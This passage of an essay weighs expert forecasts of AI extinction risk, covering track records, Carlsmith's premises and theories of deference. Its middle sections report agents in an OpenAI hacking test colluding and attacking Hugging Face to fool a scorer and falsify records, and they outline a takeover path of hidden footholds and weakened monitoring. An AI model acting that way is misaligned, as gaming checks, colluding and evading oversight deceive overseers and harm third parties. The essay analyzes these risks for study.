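That is a fair account of what went wrong, but the mistake is still relevant to forecasts of extinction. Hinton expected a technical advance to change the world outside the laboratory sooner than it did, and a forecast that AI will kill everyone within a decade requires the same kind of judgement. The mistake is a reason to distrust his dates more than his views on what networks can learn. He has also erred in the opposite direction, since until 2023 he expected machines to take decades to overtake people. Readers therefore can't correct for his bias simply by moving all his dates later.

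LeCun's record is mixed too. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a system trained only on text would never learn this, however powerful it became. By the following year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. He can still argue that they lack a proper understanding of the physical world, but he was wrong about how much they could learn from text. He deserves credit for a forecast in 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake made mostly of learning without human labels. Language models do learn mostly from unlabelled text.

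Neither man's record is good or bad enough for a layperson to choose between them on that basis. Huang's example is also weak because he chose it himself. Anyone who has made hundreds of public predictions will have made some bad ones, and an opponent who quotes only those shows very little about how often that person is wrong.

By 2022, Yudkowsky was writing as if AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people were giving that view too much weight because of who held it. Yudkowsky had also predicted disaster in 1999, when he was about 20. He expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and probably to destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, "probably around 2008 or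 2010".

Garfinkel also discussed a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky typically imagined a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and writing an AI that could improve its own code and would soon transform the world. Hanson thought that computing power and data would matter more. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of both, so Hanson's view has held up better. But he too had praised a project that turned out to be a dead end.

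Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and admitted that a complete review would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the choice by saying that Yudkowsky's admirers already knew of his successes. He later conceded that he should have explained how he found the examples and done more to support his main claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that cautious people make fewer embarrassing predictions because they make fewer predictions, and that Yudkowsky had recognised the danger from AI long before most of his critics, with many researchers since moving towards his views. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that readers should adjust for this and still give his way of seeing the problem more weight than almost anyone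 else's.

Ngo also saw a danger in rewarding caution. People who adjust their published estimates towards everyone else's, as Hinton does, will usually look more sensible than people who publish their own impressions. If audiences trust only those who adjust, they end up relying on people who defer to others, and the people who did the original thinking lose influence.

This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but Garfinkel was questioning his probabilities. Someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be a poor judge of its size. Garfinkel's examples can't establish how often Yudkowsky is wrong, because nobody has counted the predictions he got right. They count more against a claim of near certainty than they would against a claim of 10 per cent, because someone who is justified in being 99 per cent sure should be wrong only once in a hundred such cases. That test is rough, since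 the early forecasts included guesses at dates but no exact probabilities.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, explained in the same discussion why the size of the probability matters. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction by plague is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, because anyone would be left to benefit in only 0.01 per cent of cases. If the chance is below 50 per cent, the same work keeps more than half its value. Yudkowsky's record supports his probability less than it supports his arguments, but a funder who accepted both would abandon the work on plagues.

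## Examining the systems and the arguments directly

Someone who finds Yudkowsky's arguments more useful than his probabilities could treat every other expert the same way. She would ignore how worried they are and estimate the risk herself from what AI systems have done, how they perform in tests and whether the arguments for extinction are sound. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends something like this, arguing that counting the experts who hold a belief is "a poor substitute for rigorous, evidence-based decision-making". If she could follow the whole case, she would learn nothing more from the reputations of the people who make it. She can't follow all of it, but much of the direct evidence from 2026 is public, and some of it is easier to understand than a researcher's gut feeling.

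### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It gave each agent a piece of software with a known flaw and told it to break in through that flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

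Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw the agents had to use didn't allow a break-in. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions, but almost all of those active at the time joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Others worked on falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, apparently all small trials. OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to get past.

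METR's account shows that AI systems can already cooperate on a large scale against their instructions and tamper with the evidence. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the account suggests that they aimed to harm people. About 95 per cent of them were copies of a single research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of a public model, running without its usual safeguards against hacking. Other models might behave differently.

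In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view of how such behaviour could lead to an AI takeover. Agents would first have to keep a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company, and she thinks they will probably be able to do this within six months. They would then have to recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. The company would have to hand over more and more of its work, until the agents controlled the development of later systems. Governments and armed forces would have to come to depend on those systems.

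The break-in is good evidence that agents might try to keep such a foothold, and some evidence that they could draw in other models, since they recruited one another. It provides almost no evidence about how much governments and armies will depend on AI. Even if everything Cotra describes happened, people would lose power but might survive. An argument that they would go extinct requires the further premise that the agents would kill everyone or destroy something people need to live.

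Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how far AI systems have come, not a probability of takeover, and someone could share it while thinking that the remaining steps are much harder.

One commenter on her essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description of systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. LeCun said much the same about the incident. They may be right, but that isn't very reassuring, because people who fear extinction have long argued that a powerful system could do terrible harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Another commenter asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on computers with no internet connection. If that would have prevented the attack, the incident is weaker evidence that such agents are hard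 to contain and stronger evidence that their makers are careless, which also affects the risk.

The break-in can change a credence in the same way as a warning. Suppose the hearer who began at 3.1 per cent thinks such an incident was three times as likely to have happened by now if advanced AI poses a serious unsolved danger than if it doesn't. Her credence in extinction rises to 7.6 per cent, just as it did when an eminent researcher spoke out. If she then hears a warning from a researcher whom the break-in alarmed, she should not apply the factor of 3 again, because his warning rests mostly on the same evidence.

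### What a rating of "very low" covers

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in the same month as the break-in and is much less alarming. The company had already judged that a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk", and it found no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the rating more fully, as very low "but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model.

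Anthropic calls the risk very low, while Evan Hubinger, who works there, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Both can be right, because Anthropic is rating a model that exists now and Hubinger fears far more capable systems that nobody has yet built. Such a rating depends on both the model and the safeguards around it. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the risk of sabotage by this heavily used model "very low but not negligible", partly because it did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also relied on its own monitoring and security.

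A reader who concludes from such a rating that AI won't kill everyone must also assume that later models will be as harmless as this one, or that developers will notice in time if they aren't. Concluding from the rise since Mythos Preview that extinction is likely requires assuming that the danger will keep growing faster than the safeguards. Tests of a single model can't establish either assumption.

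The ratings may be too generous even for current models. In *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critic on LessWrong points out that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that Anthropic relies partly on AI models to judge the results. The company also wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. The critic argues that Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence in places, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. This is a serious objection to any forecast based on these ratings, because as models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The ratings may therefore be least reliable when the danger is greatest.

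The harm AI has done so far is no better a guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current technology, not the technology people are worried about.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Tests and incidents don't extend to extinction, so estimating that risk also requires an argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on AI risk. He did not assign the premises to fields of expertise, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

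| Premise | Probability (per cent) | Product so far (per cent) | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build and afford AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65 | 65 | Machine learning |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80 | 52 | Economics, some machine learning |
| Difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40 | 20.8 | Machine learning, some economics |
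| Damage: some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 13.5 | Machine learning, business, regulation |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 | 5.4 | Security, politics |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 5.1 | Philosophy |

The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

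None of the premises is about extinction, so a reader who thinks that half of such catastrophes would kill everyone has to halve the result, to about 2.6 per cent.

Carlsmith's method allows her to ask different experts about different premises. Suppose that Hinton convinced her that feasibility and difficulty were both certain, and that she kept Carlsmith's figures for everything else. The result would be

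0.80 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.198, or about 20 per cent.

Even if she trusted machine-learning researchers completely on the two premises they know best, that would move her estimate no further than that. If she instead accepted a security specialist's figure of 10 per cent for the chance of disempowerment, rather than Carlsmith's 40, and kept his other figures, her estimate would fall from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent.

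The difficulty premise matters because instrumental convergence would lead many different systems to seek power, which is useful for almost any goal. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of this idea mathematically. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that their theorems do not establish the version that the case for extinction needs. The idea could still be true without a proof, and the break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for it, since agents pursuing only a test score seized access that nobody had given them. But that is one incident, involving mostly one model, and the agents had been instructed to hack as part of the test.

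Carlsmith acknowledges that his numbers are shaky. When he put low and high figures into the calculation, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also says that the people he discusses these questions with most are "*heavily* selected" for being worried. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot check the revision as they can the original.

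### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Dividing an argument into many steps can lower the final probability. Most people are reluctant to call anything 99 per cent certain, so each extra premise tends to reduce the estimate even if it is almost certainly true. Someone who gives every premise 80 per cent will end at 51 per cent after three premises and 26 per cent after six. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments and companies would probably have ignored many warnings by then, which would make them more likely to fail again.

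Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* accuses Carlsmith of it. Soares suggests breaking the case for survival into steps as well. For example, survival might require companies to notice the danger, agree to slow down and then solve the technical problem. If each step is given a probability of 80 per cent, the chance of survival is 51 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. Here the same reluctance to give high probabilities makes the danger look larger.

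Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two for that. He also tried a version with only three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. In reply to Soares, he says that some conclusions do require several separate things to happen, and that survival does not obviously require every step on a list like the one above.

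Soares is right that the format can bias the answer, but the format explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. His own figures for the three-premise version, 85, 95 and 95 per cent, multiply to 77 per cent, about 17 times Carlsmith's answer from the same number of premises. They differ most on whether systems with the wrong aims would go on to disempower humanity, which Soares considers nearly five times as likely as Carlsmith does. Soares expects few useful warnings before that happens, and thinks people would keep building risky systems even if they got some. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of 2026 are modest evidence against this second claim, which a historian of arms control could judge as well as Soares can.

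Others have reached lower figures by similar methods. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument before looking at the originals and got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates allowed for uncertainty in each input and estimated the probability of a catastrophe from AI that people cannot control at about 1.6 per cent. The argument therefore doesn't give a layperson a probability she can rely on, though it does show her which questions she would have to answer to get one.

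### The case against using any number

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all such probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, but these are weak evidence of whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

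Another way to estimate the probability of extinction is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts varies with the asteroid's size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governments.

That leaves a forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that no track record could be long enough to justify trusting that judgement about rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and a second who is just as good except that she never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the better one ahead, and with another about a trillion. Hinton also refuses to go below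 1 per cent, and he could not make enough forecasts in a lifetime to test whether he is right to do so.

This objection also applies to Carlsmith's calculation, because its six inputs are judgements too. But he gives reasons for each, so a reader who disagrees with one can say why. That is better than an estimate given without reasons, though he does not supply the past cases or the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

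One reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. Whether a government restricts AI companies or leaves them alone, it is betting on whether the risk is small enough to tolerate. As Carlsmith puts it, our actions often express "bets" about the future even without an explicit forecast.

This reply shows that nobody can avoid taking a view of the risk, but it doesn't answer most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it doesn't show that anyone's view is well founded. Their argument also counts against low estimates. LeCun has no past cases or theory to support 0.01 per cent, and nobody can measure his skill at estimating rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters may exaggerate the risk, such as the isolation of the AI safety community, but if there is as little evidence as they say, they can't be confident that the true figure is low.

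Another objection is that nobody would believe two people who announced, without evidence, an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. This is a fair criticism of a forecaster who offers only a number, but it is less fair as a comparison for the risk itself, because companies are trying to build the AI systems that might pose it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report their ignorance separately from their probability. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because she has seen one star, and at most 4/6, because the three sides she hasn't seen could also have stars. If she has to give one probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star, but then nobody can tell how much of the die she hasn't seen.

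He suggests that an expert give three figures that add up to 1, for how certain she is that there will be a catastrophe, how certain she is that there won't, and how much she doesn't know. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing. Both would say "25 per cent" if asked for a single probability, because each has three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it.

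This would help with the confusion over what 10 per cent means inside a laboratory, where it can stand for enormous uncertainty. The three figures are still judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies. But an expert who had to state how much she doesn't know could not give a confident-looking number that conceals it. This would not settle what to do when experts are mostly ignorant of the answer.

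### Whom the reader still has to trust

A layperson who examines the systems and arguments directly still has to rely on testimony, because the companies hold most of the data. For the Hugging Face investigation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the records, set the dates they would cover and could remove any information that was not already public. METR reports that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

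The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and often accepted an attacking agent's version of events uncritically, and it could not rule out that they had lied. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing its report, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from giving outsiders access, although it stands by its conclusions.

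The questions that METR and OpenAI left out matter most for estimating the risk of extinction. METR did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how training produced their behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to pursue such questions after future incidents, in investigations that could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post about METR's findings, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash.

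System cards require even more trust, since the company that sells the model also tests it and decides what to publish. Only a few people outside Anthropic could say whether "very low" accurately describes Opus 5.

But trusting METR's account of the break-in is more reasonable than trusting a researcher's estimate of extinction risk. Hardwig thought that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. Others can also contradict them. Hugging Face, for example, published its own account, which matches METR's transcripts on the date the agents lost access, 13 July. A layperson who believes that about 700 agents took part is relying on people who counted them, whereas nobody has observed anything that would settle whether the risk of extinction is 10 per cent.

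### A report by a hundred experts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a compromise between trusting a few famous people and examining everything oneself. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It reviews the published evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well the safeguards work. A reader can look up the studies behind a claim or ask another expert whether the report describes them fairly.

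The experts did not try to agree on a p(doom). On loss of control, they concluded that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ways, such as working longer without help. They also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. They noted that specialists disagree about how likely a loss of control is. A layperson can therefore have some confidence in the claims about current systems, but much less in predictions about where those systems will lead.

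Many of the contributors read the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 100 people who had worked separately. Sceptics may also suspect that Bengio's fears shaped the text, since he was the chair. But he had to produce something that colleagues with other views would accept, so the report is better evidence of what the field agrees on than his own estimate of 20 per cent. It came out in February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so its description of current systems is already out of date. Readers can still see which of its claims the break-in calls into question, which they could not do with a bare percentage.

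## How far to defer, and what the estimate is for

Anyone who has looked at the statements, surveys, forecasts and incidents still has to decide how much to rely on other people's judgment. Some writers say she should follow the experts almost completely, while others say she should trust her own judgment whenever she has good reason to think the experts are wrong.

### Following the experts

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compares three ways of handling a public controversy: adopting the view that most experts hold, assessing the evidence oneself, and giving up on finding an answer. He imagines two instruments that measure the same thing, where one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Someone who can use only one should choose the more reliable one, even if the other is her own eyes.

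Huemer thinks a non-expert should believe the experts when they agree. Studying the evidence herself would lead her either to the same conclusion, which gains her nothing, or to a different one, which would probably be a mistake. When the experts disagree, he thinks she should suspend judgement, because she is unlikely to succeed where they have failed.

He also asks what a professor would do if an ordinary student studied a hard question in moral philosophy and announced the answer. Hardly any professor would adopt it on the student's word, so it is hard to see why the student should be confident in it. Similarly, few people would accept a friend's estimate of extinction risk just because the friend had spent a weekend reading about AI. They should be just as wary of an estimate they reached after a weekend of their own reading.

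A reader might combine their own judgement with the experts', as the patient in the earlier example combined his guess with the doctor's diagnosis. But that patient knew that he was right 60 per cent of the time. Huemer objects that most people overrate their own impressions, and he thinks the small gain from including them isn't worth the risk. Ritola (2012) replies in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible* that relying reasonably on authorities already requires critical thinking. That seems right, since someone has to judge who the experts are, whether they agree and whether they are biased.

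Huemer's policy doesn't support adopting Hinton's figure, because AI experts disagree. Under the policy, the reader should suspend judgement. That is different from putting the risk at zero, but the policy doesn't specify what credence she should have instead.

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, offers a version that does deal with credences. He would apply the equal weight view to almost every question. Suppose Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40 per cent sure. Lewis thinks both should settle on 60 per cent, because neither has reason to trust an estimate more for being their own. If Adam then moved back towards 80 because of the shape of the leaves, he would count the leaves twice, since he had already used them to reach 80.

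Lewis has a good reply to people who dismiss experts for being biased or having a poor record: "How are you better?" No one has a record of forecasting extinction, which weakens the case for trusting Hinton's estimate but gives a layperson no reason to trust her own estimate of zero.

His policy is harder to follow when it is unclear whose opinions to count. He points out that in the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said it was impossible to make a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the Manhattan Project physicists would have said it was possible. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. A reader who defers to "the experts" has to choose between such groups, and that choice can matter more than how she averages the estimates within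 them.

Lewis suggests that people in this position use their own judgement to identify which considerations matter, then defer to experts on how much weight each deserves. A reader could do this with Carlsmith's premises. If a field is too divided for even this to work, Lewis says modesty can offer only "a counsel of despair".

### Trusting one's own judgement

Yudkowsky defends more independence in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks that whether someone can expect to outdo the authorities depends on the authorities' incentives. Mispriced shares in large companies are very hard to find, because anyone who spots the error can make money by correcting it. But a central bank may keep a bad policy for years, because the people who run it lose little by being wrong.

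He doubts that any general rule about deference can work. If everyone moved towards the majority view, he argues, atheists would have to move a long way towards believing in God. Lewis avoids this result and puts the probability that God exists at about 10 per cent, because most believers did not reach their belief independently and the better-informed tend to be atheists. His reasons are respectable, but he had to rely heavily on his own judgement to decide whose opinions to discount.

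Yudkowsky's test gives a reader some reason to distrust experts on extinction, since a researcher loses very little if their estimate is badly wrong. But the reader also loses very little by being wrong. Yudkowsky himself warns in a later chapter, *Living in an inadequate world*, that trying to model where institutions fail is "a pretty perilous undertaking".

He does defer to some people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to abandon projects that are going badly. She wanted to improvise a class and see what happened, but he spent about two months helping to write a careful script, which failed when a group tried it. Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, so afterwards he was more reluctant to overrule her. An outsider would have backed him, because he had a more impressive record of teaching reasoning. He learned to trust her by seeing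 her judgement turn out better than his, but a layperson can't learn in this way whether to trust Hinton about extinction.

### Positions in between

Ben Garfinkel, who questioned Yudkowsky's forecasting record, wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that it is reasonable for people who are new to the subject to defer to others, as long as they take track records into account. He thought they should give Yudkowsky's views no more weight than they give those of anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He worried that overestimates of the risk lead people to neglect other dangers, make them anxious and damage the reputation of those who work on the problem.

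This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a layperson distinguish between most of the people they hear from. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction, so a better record is only a weak reason to prefer one careful person's estimate to another's. In practice, someone who follows Garfinkel's advice will give many people similar weights, much as Lewis recommends.

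Richard Ngo argued in the comments that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously rather than setting exact credences. Rohin Shah replied that this suits researchers, whose job is to find new ideas, but not people who must decide now, such as a funder choosing between work on AI and work on plagues.

Ngo answered that funders should combine the experts' advice instead of their probabilities. They would choose several experts, decide how far to trust each, and spend a corresponding share of the money as that expert recommends. The advantage is that an expert's advice reflects both how frightened he is and what he thinks would work. Shah accepted the method as reasonable but pointed out that the degree of trust still matters, since cutting one person's share from 50 to 30 per cent moves a fifth of the money.

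Another common practice is to defer "at a discount". An employee of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, described being persuaded by worried experts' arguments and then lowering the resulting estimate to about 5 per cent to allow for social pressure and other biases among those experts.

The same employee saw that this could reward exaggeration. If listeners halve every estimate, a researcher who thinks the risk is 20 per cent has to say 40 to convince them of it. Once they notice the exaggeration and start dividing by four, he has to say 80, and they will take an honest colleague who still says 20 to mean 5.

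Someone else in the discussion doubted that researchers were responding in this way, and Hinton at least seems to do the opposite. His usual estimate of 10 to 20 per cent already includes a reduction to allow for other people's opinions, so a listener who halves it to be safe is discounting it a second time. A reader should therefore have a specific reason for each reduction, such as a speaker's financial interest, and not reduce everybody's estimate by the same amount.

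### Why experts should publish their own impressions

Experts who publish only their adjusted figures can seem to confirm one another, like the two researchers who both moved to 30 per cent. Lewis shows how this can then mislead a third person, Charlie, whose own impression is that the tree is 40 per cent likely to be an oak. Beatrice has already moved from 40 to 60 per cent because of Adam, who has stayed at 80. Charlie averages their current figures with his own and gets

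(80 + 60 + 40) / 3 = 60 per cent.

He should have used Beatrice's own impression, which gives

(80 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 53 per cent.

Adam's opinion has influenced Charlie one and a half times, once directly and half a time through Beatrice.

The effect grows when many people do this in turn. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. Each person announced a mixture of his own observation and the average of the earlier guesses. The more people relied on that average, the more slowly the crowd approached the cow's true weight.

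Early mistakes are hard to remove from such a crowd. If everyone ignores the others, the first person's observation makes up 1 per cent of the average after 100 guesses. That share rises to 11 per cent if everyone gives half the weight to the crowd, and to 66 per cent if they give it nine-tenths, so the 100 people are mostly repeating what one person saw. Something similar could happen with p(doom) if researchers take their figures from earlier surveys and then answer the next one.

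But each person in the crowd may still be right to defer, since the average is usually better than a single guess. Lewis therefore recommends that people usually publish their own impressions, so that others can use them, but act on estimates they have adjusted for other people's views. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own unorthodox theories but thinks an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy.

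Lewis also admits that a community in which everybody deferred would stop making discoveries. A community needs some people to pursue arguments they think are probably wrong, because occasionally one of those arguments will turn out to be right. The AI Impacts surveys would be more useful if they collected both figures from researchers, as Hinton happened to give both in METR's question-and-answer session.

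### What three readers can check

In an hour, a layperson can find out which outcome and period an estimate refers to, what the speaker stands to gain, and whether equally eminent people disagree. She can also read the main results of a survey, but she can't judge whether Hinton's arguments are better than LeCun's. If she spent the hour on their interviews, she would mostly learn which man is more persuasive.

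She will have to rely on researchers' reputations for most of what she knows about the technology, but she should consider many researchers, not just the one she heard first. Because they disagree, she also shouldn't be nearly certain either way.

A legislator can do much more. She can question Hinton and LeCun together and require each to answer the other's best argument, the kind of exchange Goldman thought a novice could learn from. She can ask them for their own impressions, and ask security specialists about the steps AI researchers know little about. She may also be able to get outside investigators better access to a company's records than METR had at OpenAI.

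Reputation is a good guide to whom she should invite, but it should count for much less when she votes. A law will burden people who may not share her trust in Hinton, so she should be able to defend it with evidence they can examine. Anand Vaidya argues in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking* that thinking critically about public policy has value beyond making beliefs more reliable. That is especially plausible for someone whose job includes giving reasons to the public.

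A machine-learning researcher can test some of the premises herself, such as whether a training method makes systems pursue aims nobody intended. Where she understands the whole argument, Hinton's fame should have almost no effect on her estimate. She may still need other people's judgement on biology, war or government, but Hinton is mostly a layperson in those fields too.

If Lewis is right, even she should not act on her own impression alone, because her colleagues are as likely to be right as she is. But when she answers a survey, she should report what she concluded from the evidence rather than repeat Hinton's 10 per cent, because other people are relying on her to have examined that evidence.

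### The bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing

People would refuse to board Hinton's bus at a 1 per cent chance of crashing as well as at 10, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a passenger expects to live another 40 years and would certainly die in a crash. Boarding costs her an average of

0.10 × 40 = 4 years at 10 per cent, or 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years at 1 per cent.

If a safe bus leaves an hour later, she should wait for it in both cases. Forty years is about 350,000 hours, so an hour's wait is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is higher than one in 350,000.

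Now suppose there is no other bus, and staying behind means losing something she values as much as a year of life. At 10 per cent she should still stay behind, because she would be giving up one year to avoid an average loss of four. At 1 per cent she should board. Her decision changes at a probability of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.

Precautions against AI also differ from refusing to board because they remove only part of the risk. If *C* is the cost of a precaution, *s* the share of the risk it removes and *L* the loss from a catastrophe, it is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is higher than

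*C* / (*s* × *L*).

The table applies this to extinction, counting the loss as eight billion lives. The figures for the two precautions, inspections and a pause, are invented. Inspections lead to some deaths because the money could have paid for healthcare, and a pause does so because it delays new medicines.

| Precaution | Cost in lives | Share of risk removed (per cent) | Expected lives saved if the risk is 1 per cent | Expected lives saved if the risk is 10 per cent | Worth taking if the risk is above (per cent) |
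|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection of laboratories | 200,000 | 2 | 1.6 million | 16 million | 0.125 |
| Ten-year worldwide pause | 200 million | 50 | 40 million | 400 million | 5 |

With these figures, people who put the risk at 1 per cent and at 10 per cent should both support inspections but disagree about the pause. Someone who shares LeCun's figure of 0.01 per cent should oppose both. Hinton's comparison therefore supports modest precautions such as inspections, but a government considering a long pause needs to know whether he is right to call 1 per cent foolishly low.

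People who agree about the probability can also disagree about the pause because they count the loss differently. If the loss includes 100 billion people who would otherwise have lived later, a pause would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.4 per cent.

According to Common Dreams, Hinton also told the *Guardian* that if AI takes over "you don't get a second chance". That is a reason not to wait for proof and to prefer measures that keep a later slowdown possible, such as the pacing tools that the laboratories' employees requested in July 2026, though it doesn't make a takeover more likely.

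For many private decisions, it matters little whether the risk of extinction is 1 or 10 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent should still keep saving for her pension, because by her own estimate there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives the decade and she needs the money.

The same arithmetic shows how much trust in Hinton each policy requires. Suppose a legislator thinks either Hinton is right and the risk is 10 per cent, or he is wrong and it is zero. She should support inspections if she gives him more than one chance in 80 of being right, because 10 per cent divided by 80 is 0.125 per cent. She should support the pause only if she thinks he is more likely to be right than wrong. Hinton easily deserves more than one chance in 80, unlike a crank who predicts disaster. Giving him better than even odds is much harder to justify when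 LeCun thinks he is wrong.
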